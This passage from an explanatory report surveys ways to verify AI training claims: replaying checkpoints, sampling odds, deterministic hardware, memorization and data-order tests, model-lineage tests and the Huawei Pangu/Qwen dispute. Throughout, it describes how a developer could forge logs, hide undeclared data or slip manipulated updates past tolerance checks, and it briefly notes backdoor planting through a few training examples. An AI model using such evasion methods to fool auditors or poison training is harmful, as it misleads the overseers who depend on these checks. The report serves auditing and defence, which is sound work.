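3. The checker examines the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. The checker measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest movements in each pass through the data.
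5. For each of these segments, the checker loads the first checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps on the same data.
6. The checker measures the distance between the replayed weights and the logged ones. The segment passes if the distance is no greater than a threshold, *δ*.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, and they expected a forger's errors to show most clearly in large ones. The checker has to set the threshold in advance, and the right value depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment. They suggest the average size of a few ordinary updates as one option.

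The developer can keep its data private until the checker asks for particular batches, because the published hashes prevent the developer from substituting other batches. If the run goes through its data once, a checker who replays 1 per cent of the steps needs to see only about 1 per cent of the text.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later studies, which *SciCheck* cites, showed that forged records could pass the check with less computation than that. Newer systems still rerun segments of the training, usually picked at random, but compare the results in other ways.

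### The odds of finding a false step

Suppose a share *f* of the logged steps is false, meaning that the logged batch and settings do not produce the logged weights. If the checker replays *n* steps chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false step = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of steps that are false | Steps replayed | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
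| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| One step in 1.15 million | 300 | 0.03% |

For a 95 per cent chance, the checker needs about 3 ÷ *f* replays, whether the run has ten thousand steps or a million.

The formula assumes that a replay exposes every false step it covers. If it exposes only half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and the 95 per cent in the first row falls to 78 per cent.

The developer must also be unable to predict which steps will be checked, so the public random number that selects them should appear only after the developer has committed to its log. Announcing a fixed number of draws one at a time during the run is risky because, as *SciCheck* points out, the developer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the remaining steps.

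Finally, the replayed segments have to belong to the run that produced the released model. Otherwise a developer could log one honest run and release a model from another. *OVIG* guards against this with a single ordered list of checkpoints, in which the checkpoint that ends one segment also starts the next. The first checkpoint has to match the declared starting model, and the last has to match the finished one. The checker can confirm this for the entire run because it only has to compare hashes.

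### What replay would cost for Llama 3.1 405B

If Meta had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the log would contain about 1,150 segments. Replaying one would take about 0.1 per cent of the run's computation and cost $60,000 to $120,000, based on the lowest and highest estimates of the run's cost. A university group with a hundred H100s could replay a segment in about ten days, while the whole run would take it thirty years.

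Replaying ten segments would cost roughly $1 million. If half of the run's segments were false, the checker would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment were false, the chance of finding it would be about 1 per cent, because that chance equals the share of the run that the checker replays.

Sampling therefore works well for claims about most of a run, such as the amount of computation or the general procedure, but badly for claims that a single batch could refute, such as the exclusion of benchmark questions. Small faults also matter for security, because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

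Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation each replay needs but takes more storage. In each row of this table, the checker replays 300 segments and has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of the run's segments.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage, with optimizer state | Share of the run replayed | Cost of the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 petabytes | 26% | $16–31 million |
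| 100 | 47 petabytes | 2.6% | $1.6–3.1 million |
| 1 | 4,700 petabytes | 0.03% | $16,000–31,000 |

These figures assume that the false steps are bunched together, which is the hardest case for the checker. If 1 per cent of the steps were false and scattered at random, nearly every 1,000-step segment would contain about ten of them, and replaying one or two segments would probably be enough to detect the falsification.

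The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise for a run this expensive. The checkpoints would fit in Meta's storage system, and the replays would add less than 3 per cent to the computation.

### Why honest replays differ

A checker who repeats an honest segment will often get slightly different weights, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

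AI chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. To save time, a chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their partial totals. The order in which it combines them can depend on which processor finishes first, and different models of chip split the work differently. A tiny difference in one training step changes the starting point of the next, so the difference can grow.

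In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type of chip reproduced its own results exactly, but the three types produced different models.

Donaghy and colleagues call the first property determinism. They call the second property, exact agreement between different kinds of hardware, reproducibility. Rounding order is only one obstacle to reproducibility. Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed can produce different random numbers on two chips.

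### The gap that a tolerance opens

A verifier can accept small differences between the original and repeated results, as proof-of-learning does by setting a threshold. The threshold has to be larger than almost any difference that honest training produces, and the verifier will also accept a false result whose difference stays below it.

Longer segments save storage, but they need a looser threshold because honest differences build up over a segment. This can make them easier to manipulate. *OVIG* tested how often a manipulated update could change a chosen prediction and still pass a check on the distance between weights. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, no manipulation succeeded with one-step segments, but 13 per cent succeeded with 100-step segments and 100 per cent with 2,000-step segments. On an image model, 60 per cent succeeded even with one-step segments.

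*OVIG* proposes a different comparison, for customers who pay another company to train an existing model further. A committee replays random segments of the training and compares gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to adjust each weight. Later stages of an update can shrink a deviation, so it is easier to see in the gradients than in the weights. The committee also looks at the whole spread of differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. The limits are three times the largest differences recorded beforehand in honest training runs on several kinds of chip.

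The team tried this on ten types of chip. None of the manipulations that stayed within the limits changed the chosen prediction, even with 2,000-step segments. The check also caught four cruder kinds of cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch, in every test. For a million-step run that adjusts only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, the team estimates that a five-member committee replaying 5 per cent of the run would add 14.3 per cent to the computation.

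Replaying 5 per cent of a run gives a 5 per cent chance of catching a fault in one segment, so the system also requires the training company to put down a deposit, which it loses if a segment fails. At 5 per cent, the deposit has to be roughly twenty times what the company would gain by cheating. In the team's example, about $500 is enough. But a developer of a leading model might gain billions from a false claim, and it is hard to see who could make it deposit twenty times as much. The system also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it gives the committee access to the training data.

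Limits that are too tight cause false alarms, and the chance of at least one rises with the number of segments replayed, by the same formula as the chance of detection. If an honest segment fails 1 per cent of the time, a checker who replays 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *OVIG* reports a failure rate of 1.1 per cent when limits set on one dataset were used on another, though most of its other tests gave much lower rates.

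Faulty chips can cause false alarms too. If a chip returned a wrong number during a step without reporting an error, as some did in the Llama run, that step would fail a correct replay even if the developer was honest. A checker should therefore treat one failed segment as a reason to replay it again, preferably on the developer's type of chip, and not as proof of fraud.

### What deterministic training costs

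A developer can make a tolerance unnecessary by forcing its chips to add numbers in a fixed order, if the checker uses the same type of chip. The cost depends on how the developer divides the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that determinism added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the cost of training a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Most of the increase came from the attention calculation. For a $100 million run, the same percentages would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million, which exceeds the cost of replaying ten segments.

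In that test, each chip worked on its own share of the batch. Very large models often need tensor parallelism as well, in which several chips share a single matrix multiplication and combine their results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the existing deterministic settings for combining results reduce the rate at which chips exchange data by 64 to 89 per cent. The effect on total training time depends on how long the chips spend communicating. Meta used tensor parallelism for Llama 3.1 405B, so the lower estimate may not apply to such a run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to solve the problem.

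*DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of a common attention program can cut throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. It also reports that reordering the work made the affected part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

*DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. A developer that already trains this way would need little extra preparation for exact replay on the same chips.

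Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model writes much of its own training text. A checker who wants to confirm that the model wrote it has to regenerate that text too. With ordinary software, the text can change depending on how many other requests the chip is handling at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers removed this effect, at first reducing throughput by about 61.5 per cent. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34 per cent and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

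### Exact replay on different chips

An auditor may not have the developer's type of chip, or may not want to rely on the same hardware. Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical results on different types of chip. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer's calculation. Differences between chips appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Occasionally the two chips' values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded numbers close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice where necessary.

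Auditors needed only 20 to 25 such corrections per step. The method exactly reproduced the full training of an image model with 23 million weights and the further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step.

The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run, which nobody could afford for a leading model, but the scheme's method for settling disputes could still be useful. Both parties hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,150 checkpoints, about 11 comparisons would find the segment where their checkpoints first differ, and a judge would then need to repeat only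 that segment.

*Verde* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a customer gives the same job to several trainers and a referee settles any disagreement. The customer gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest. The paper tests this on models with up to 8 billion weights. It warns that the trainers should be unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, which could happen if they rent the same data centre. Paying even one extra trainer would double the bill for a large run.

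Verde relies on a software library called RepOps, which makes every type of chip do its arithmetic in the same order. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it for a complete pretraining run, in which Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on one machine, including an Apple computer or one with an ordinary Nvidia graphics card, and should get exactly the published result.

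One step covers 4.7 million tokens. At the speed the team reports, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay it, and a home computer would take much longer. Replaying all of the roughly 85,000 steps would take one H100 more than two years, so the team wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the volunteers covered every step, they would find even a fault in a single batch. Until then, the sampling formula applies to their checks too.

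This degree of reproducibility made the run cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimized software, even though the team used 8-bit numbers to speed it up. After 400 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit numbers. A fivefold increase would raise the cost of the Llama run from $60–120 million to $300–600 million. The team expects to remove some of the overhead, such as the six seconds it spent hashing the model at every step. Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary, so auditors depend partly on software from the company whose model they are checking.

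### Replaying steps while the run is still going

Liu and Sharma avoid most of the storage problem by having the developer's own machines do the replays during training. For every update, their software records hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, along with a short fingerprint of the weights. It then derives a random number from the record, and in 1 per cent of cases it goes back to the state before the update, which is still in memory, and repeats the calculation. Both calculations run on the same chips, which avoids the differences between types of chip. The outside verifier only checks the record as it arrives, which takes a single processor core.

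Replaying separate steps is a much better use of computation than replaying long segments. Suppose a run the size of Llama's contains 300 consecutive false updates. Replaying ten 1,000-step segments would take about 1 per cent of the run's computation and would probably miss them all. Liu and Sharma's method also repeats 1 per cent of the updates, but it would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false update. It would still miss a single false update 99 per cent of the time.

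Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the two-chip tests, it slowed training by up to 19 per cent and used up to 11 per cent more memory. They also added, removed and swapped training text. The method almost always detected changes as large as earlier research had found necessary to poison a model.

These results depend on several assumptions. The verifier needs the complete starting state, including the initial weights. The training program must be too short to hide training data in its own code. Most importantly, Liu and Sharma disguise the code of the signing program and assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because the developer owns the machines and employs expert engineers. Liu and Sharma describe a stricter version that would replace this assumption with a cryptographic proof,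 but they built the faster version that relies on it.

### Judging whether a run looks genuine

*SciCheck* tests both replay and a possible alternative, which is to look for signs of fraud in the training statistics. The checker first trains a reference model by the developer's procedure. At every step of both runs, the software records figures such as the loss, the size of the gradient and how far the weights moved. A second model learns from the reference run's figures and flags unusual steps in the developer's run. The checker also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

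The team tested three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, in 1,620 training runs. The combined check rejected every run in which the developer had tampered with the gradients or corrupted part of the training data. It also rejected 4.4 per cent of the honest runs of the image classifier, but none for the other two networks.

Made-up records were harder to catch. When a tenth of the record was invented, between 31 and 47 per cent of the runs passed, depending on the network. The sampling formula predicts about 35 per cent for ten replays. When half was invented, none passed. The statistics were almost useless here, because the detectors rated an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer can copy realistic figures from a real run, so convincing statistics are weak evidence that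 the training took place.

The image classifier also shows that a loose tolerance can let skipped steps go undetected. The allowed error was sometimes as high as 84 per cent of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. One dishonest run passed even though the checker happened to replay a segment in which the developer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps.

The full check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. The replays alone took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and were about as accurate as the full check, or slightly more so. For a large model, a checker should skip the reference run and use the compute for more replays.

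### How far these tests are from the largest runs

| System | Largest model tested | Size of Llama 3.1 405B relative to it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | 3,500 times | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a full repeat by the auditor |
| *Verde* | 8 billion | 50 times | At least one extra trainer |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion, most of them frozen in the cost test | 100 times | 14.3% more computation |
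| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 250 times | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | 200 times | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| *SciCheck* | 500,000 | 800,000 times | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining |

The gap in training computation is larger than the gap in number of weights, because larger models also train on more text. OPEN-1B is the only model in the table that went through a long pretraining run from start to finish under its system, and that run used about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The Llama run used roughly ten thousand times as many, on 16,384 chips instead of 48.

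Some of the checking work should grow more slowly than the run. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault when 1 per cent of the segments are faulty, a checker needs to replay about 300 segments, whatever the size of the run. The time spent on communication between machines is less predictable. OPEN-1B's deterministic software was 6.8 times slower than ordinary software on one machine with eight chips. On six machines it was 5.2 times slower, partly because a slow network also delayed ordinary training. But with two machines, one step that combines their results took 1.13 times as long as the standard method, and with six it took 3.54 times as long. Nobody has published the same measurement for thousands of machines.

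## Testing the finished model for traces of its training

Replaying training steps requires checkpoints, the training text and suitable chips, and a checker may not have all of these. But training leaves statistical traces in a model, and some of them take little compute to measure. Staff in clinical trials do a similar check when they test a patient's blood to see whether the patient took the drug. A clear sample may only mean that the drug has left the body, and traces of training also fade.

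### Memory of recent batches

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on. They measure this by comparing losses:

memory of a passage = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.2 on held-out text and 3.0 on passages from the training segment it has just finished. Its memory of those passages is the difference, 0.2. This memory should be about zero at earlier checkpoints, because the model had not yet been trained on the passages, and it shrinks again at later checkpoints. If a training log is genuine, the memory of each segment's text should therefore peak at the checkpoint saved right after that segment.

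The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The peaks appeared where they should have, according to the log. They also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order, and were clearer in the version with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when updates are small.

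A checker needs only about 1 per cent of the text from each segment, so checking every segment takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For the Llama run, that would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The checker still needs the checkpoints and the training text, so the final weights alone aren't enough for this test.

Choi and colleagues tried several ways of faking a training log. In one, they joined the start of one run to the end of another, as a developer might do to hide what the second run had trained on. The model showed no memorization of the text logged before the join. In another, they invented checkpoints by averaging two real ones, and the memorization peaks disappeared.

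The researchers also skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's text. To estimate how much was skipped, the checker measures how much the model's memory of each passage rose during the segment and compares this with the rise for held-out passages, which the model did not train on. The checker sets a threshold that a tenth of held-out passages fall below. Skipped passages should fall below it at about the same rate, so if 4 per cent of all logged passages do, at most about 40 per cent of the logged text was skipped (4 ÷ 10). This estimate consistently separated honest segments from those with skipped text. Because it is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to replay the segment but does not prove cheating.

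### Traces of the data order

A model partly forgets its training text as training continues. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a finished model therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to text it saw later in training. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not depend on the order used in a particular run. If a model does give higher probabilities to the passages that came later in that order, it probably came from that run.

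Here is an invented example with five passages:

| Passage | Position in training | Model's loss | Rank, from highest loss to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Only B and C are out of place, each by one, so *ρ* = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. For an unrelated model, all 120 possible rankings of five passages are equally likely. One of them gives a correlation of 1, and four give 0.9. The p-value, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least this high, is therefore 5 ÷ 120, or about 4 per cent.

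In real models the correlation is much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many more passages. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give an unconvincing p-value of about 0.16, but a million give about 10⁻²³. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtract the loss of an unrelated model, which cuts the number of passages needed about tenfold.

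They tested more than 40 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three weakest results came from models whose further training had badly damaged them, raising their pretraining loss from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of pretraining.

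The test also exposed what looks like a labelling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed. Its predictions showed no significant correlation with the order of the data in that version, but they did correlate with the order in the original version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so the model apparently trained on the original.

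When a checker has only a piece of text, a method from Kuditipudi and colleagues can test whether a particular model wrote it. They repeat the last part of the model's original training with the data in a different order, then compare how probable the text is under the original model and under the repeats. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, though results varied widely. The test used existing OLMo checkpoints, and making new ones for a large model would be expensive.

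All of these p-values are valid only if the developer recorded the order honestly. A developer that wrote its log afterwards could sort the passages by the finished model's loss and get a perfect correlation. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose calculating the order and the random starting weights from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different order, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

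Developers may also refuse to reveal their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the training order of only some of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would be enough to test whether a model came from a particular run, but it would reveal little about the rest.

### Whether two models share an origin

A checker who has two models' weights can test, without any training data, whether one model was developed from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which each compute one number. Shuffling the units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble unit 3,000. But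 if one model began as a copy of the other, its units usually stay in their original places.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then uses Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. A perfect match would happen by chance one time in 120 with five units, and almost never with thousands.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. The test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's usual number format. One related model had trained on another 750 billion tokens after the split. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares an origin with Meta's Llama 2 70B.

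Training on the same data did not cause false alarms. The team trained two models on one dataset from different random weights, and the tests classified them as independent. The tests also classify a model trained on another model's answers (distillation) as independent of the other model, because no weights pass between the two.

Anyone who wants to hide a copied model can shuffle its units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that works even if the units have been shuffled or the two models have different designs. It matches the models' units twice, using two sets of weights that have to be shuffled in the same way, and checks whether the matches agree. The result behaved like a p-value on 141 unrelated pairs of models, though it isn't an exact one. The test can also compare individual layers, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make two smaller models.

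Without the weights, a checker has to rely on the models' answers, which are much weaker evidence of origin. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares models by their one-word answers. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that one came from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant.

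Answers are more convincing when they reveal knowledge that few models have. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes how people used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions to test whether the model Llama3-V had copied another model, MiniCPM. Two teams are unlikely to have taught their models the same obscure inscriptions by chance.

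### Guessing whether a document was in the data

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. The simplest method is to check whether the model's loss on the document is unusually low. Membership inference would be an obvious way to test whether OpenAI's model was trained on Tristan Buckmaster's unpublished Navier–Stokes drafts, but either result would be hard to interpret.

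A low loss on the drafts might only mean that they use standard mathematical phrases, or that the model was trained on the published papers that the drafts relied on. A high loss would not rule out that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts, because a model trained on them once could retain little of them.

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the documents it flags if few of the documents it checks were in the training data. Suppose a test detects half of the documents that were in the data and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the data, the test will correctly flag 50, miss 50 and wrongly flag 495. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged documents will have been in the data.

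A developer may be able to dispute even a correct accusation that a model was trained on a particular item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to forge a training log that leaves the item out. For each batch that contained the item, the forger searches for another batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and logs that one instead. A checker who replays the step gets nearly the logged weights and accepts it.

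In experiments, researchers could dispute an accusation that a model was trained on a particular image by finding another batch of data that had the same effect on the model. This worked for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It failed for unusual images, because no other batch had the same effect. An accusation about a highly distinctive document should therefore be harder to dispute, although these experiments used only small image models.

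The forgery works because the replay allows small differences and the developer can choose the batches after training. Exact replay would expose it, and Choi and colleagues argue that fixing the data order in advance also blocks it. In practice, the strength of a membership claim depends on which records the developer must produce in response.

### Why undeclared data escapes these tests

A checker can test whether a model remembers a passage only if they know which passage to test. A developer can therefore train on everything in its log, so that all the expected traces appear, and also on text the log omits. Liu and Sharma, who instead replay random steps during training, make the same objection to tests based on memory and data order.

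| Test | What the checker needs | What a positive result supports | Why it misses undeclared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of recent batches | Checkpoints and a sample of the logged text | The model trained on the logged text at the logged time | The checker tests only logged text |
| Data order | The model's probabilities and some text in its logged order | The model came from that run | Extra text leaves the correlation in place |
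| Shared origin | Both models' weights | The models share starting weights | The test ignores the training data |
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities and the suspected document | The document may have been in the data | The checker has to guess the document, and the model may have forgotten it |

Choi and colleagues tried this by adding undeclared text to one segment of a GPT-2 run. One version added 50 per cent more text from the same source, and another added 5 per cent from GitHub. The memory test detected neither addition, but replaying the segment revealed both. The weights had also moved unusually far during that segment, so a checker could tell which segment to replay. A developer could hide this large change by skipping some of the declared text to make room for the addition. The team concedes that its methods would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

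Some of the most important additions to the training data are tiny. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, which is about 0.6 per cent of one of the Llama run's largest batches and less than a hundred-millionth of its pretraining text. Training on the benchmark could raise the model's score without noticeably changing its memory of anything else.

A developer could also train on undeclared data first and on the declared data afterwards. Chan and colleagues conclude that a checker needs the training record to rule out the use of another dataset. Tests of the finished model can sometimes expose a false claim that data was excluded, but passing them doesn't show that the claim is true.

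### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba. The accusation mattered to Huawei partly because the company presented Pangu as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

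The accusation, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, rests on a simple measurement. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, which are large tables of weights. For each matrix, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they vary. Plotted layer by layer, these numbers form four curves for each model. The group then measured how closely Pangu's curves matched Qwen's:

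| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had used upcycling, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. They showed that the curves had survived upcycling in an earlier Qwen model, whose developer had disclosed the process. Pangu and Qwen were also similar in other parts of the network.

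Evidence also came from outside the weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in the Chinese outlet TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend hardware. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse code for running a model without copying the model's weights. Someone later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

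The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so the curves can be smooth, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by accident. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98. Yoon and colleagues say they calculated p-values but report none. They also found correlations of up to 0.9 between models within the Qwen family. Those models might share some history, or they might share only a design and training methods.

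Later studies differ on how reliable the measure is. Zhang and Goldstein found that it separated related from unrelated models with 99.6 per cent accuracy on a benchmark of models with known origins. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that it "saturates at high values" even for independent models. Both findings could be right if related models score higher still. In the second paper, models score at least 0.998 against their own fine-tuned versions, above Pangu's 0.927. But those versions had changed much less than an upcycled model would have, so Pangu's lower score doesn't clear Huawei.

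A score like this means little without the scores of many unrelated pairs for comparison. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall that people argued about the 0.927 score for days before seeing it alongside such comparisons, and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Their tool combines HonestAGI's measure with three others, always reports the scores of unrelated pairs, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. In a test on 13 models with documented origins, it identified every parent and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, but the tool still provides a much better basis for an accusation than a single correlation.

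The second test by Zhu and colleagues could have provided much stronger evidence. They had published it in February 2025, it works on models with different designs, and both companies had released their models' weights. A neutral group could have compared each of Pangu's layers with Qwen's and run the same comparison on many unrelated models. A clear match between thousands of hidden units would have been very hard to explain as coincidence.

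Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, which makes some comparisons harder. Zhang and Goldstein got around this by comparing only the tokens that two models share. When they replaced the tokens in a small Qwen model and trained it on another 12 billion tokens, their test still matched all 896 channels in the part of the model that represents tokens. In the 2026 version of their paper, they list Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

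A test that found no match would have supported Huawei's claim without proving it, since someone might have disguised the weights in a way the test couldn't detect. To prove that training started from random weights, Huawei would have needed records from the run. It could have given a neutral checker the random seed and the early checkpoints, along with hashes published during training that linked them to the released model. The checker could then have regenerated the starting weights from the seed and repeated some of the first training steps. This would not have shown whether Huawei had trained Pangu on text generated by Qwen.

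## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware

To settle the dispute over Pangu with training records, Huawei would have had to show a checker early checkpoints of a commercial model, which many developers would refuse to do. With cryptography, a developer can prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers involved. A developer can also train on chips that sign a statement of which program they ran. Signed statements take far less computation than proofs, but the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

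### What a proof of training would show

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a language model, the developer would prove a statement like this:

> Training by procedure P, from the starting weights with hash A, on the dataset with hash B, produces the weights with hash C.

The checker receives the hashes and a proof, but no weights or training text. If the statement is false, nobody knows a practical way to construct a proof that passes. A single false batch would make a proof covering every step fail, but a checker who replays only a sample of steps can miss it.

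It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but a simple trick works for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in training. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying A by B gives C:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*. With *r* = (1, 2), B × *r* is (17, 23), and both sides come to (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, C × *r* would be (63, 145) and the test would fail.

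Freivalds' algorithm, a random test of whether two matrices were multiplied correctly, saves no work on very small matrices. But for two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a common size in Llama 3.1 405B, the full calculation takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications and the test about 800 million. The checker has to see the matrices to run this test. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that by combining similar random tests with commitments to the numbers.

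### Why proofs cost so much

Freivalds' algorithm requires exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. The two sides of the test add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make the two sides differ even when the developer is honest.

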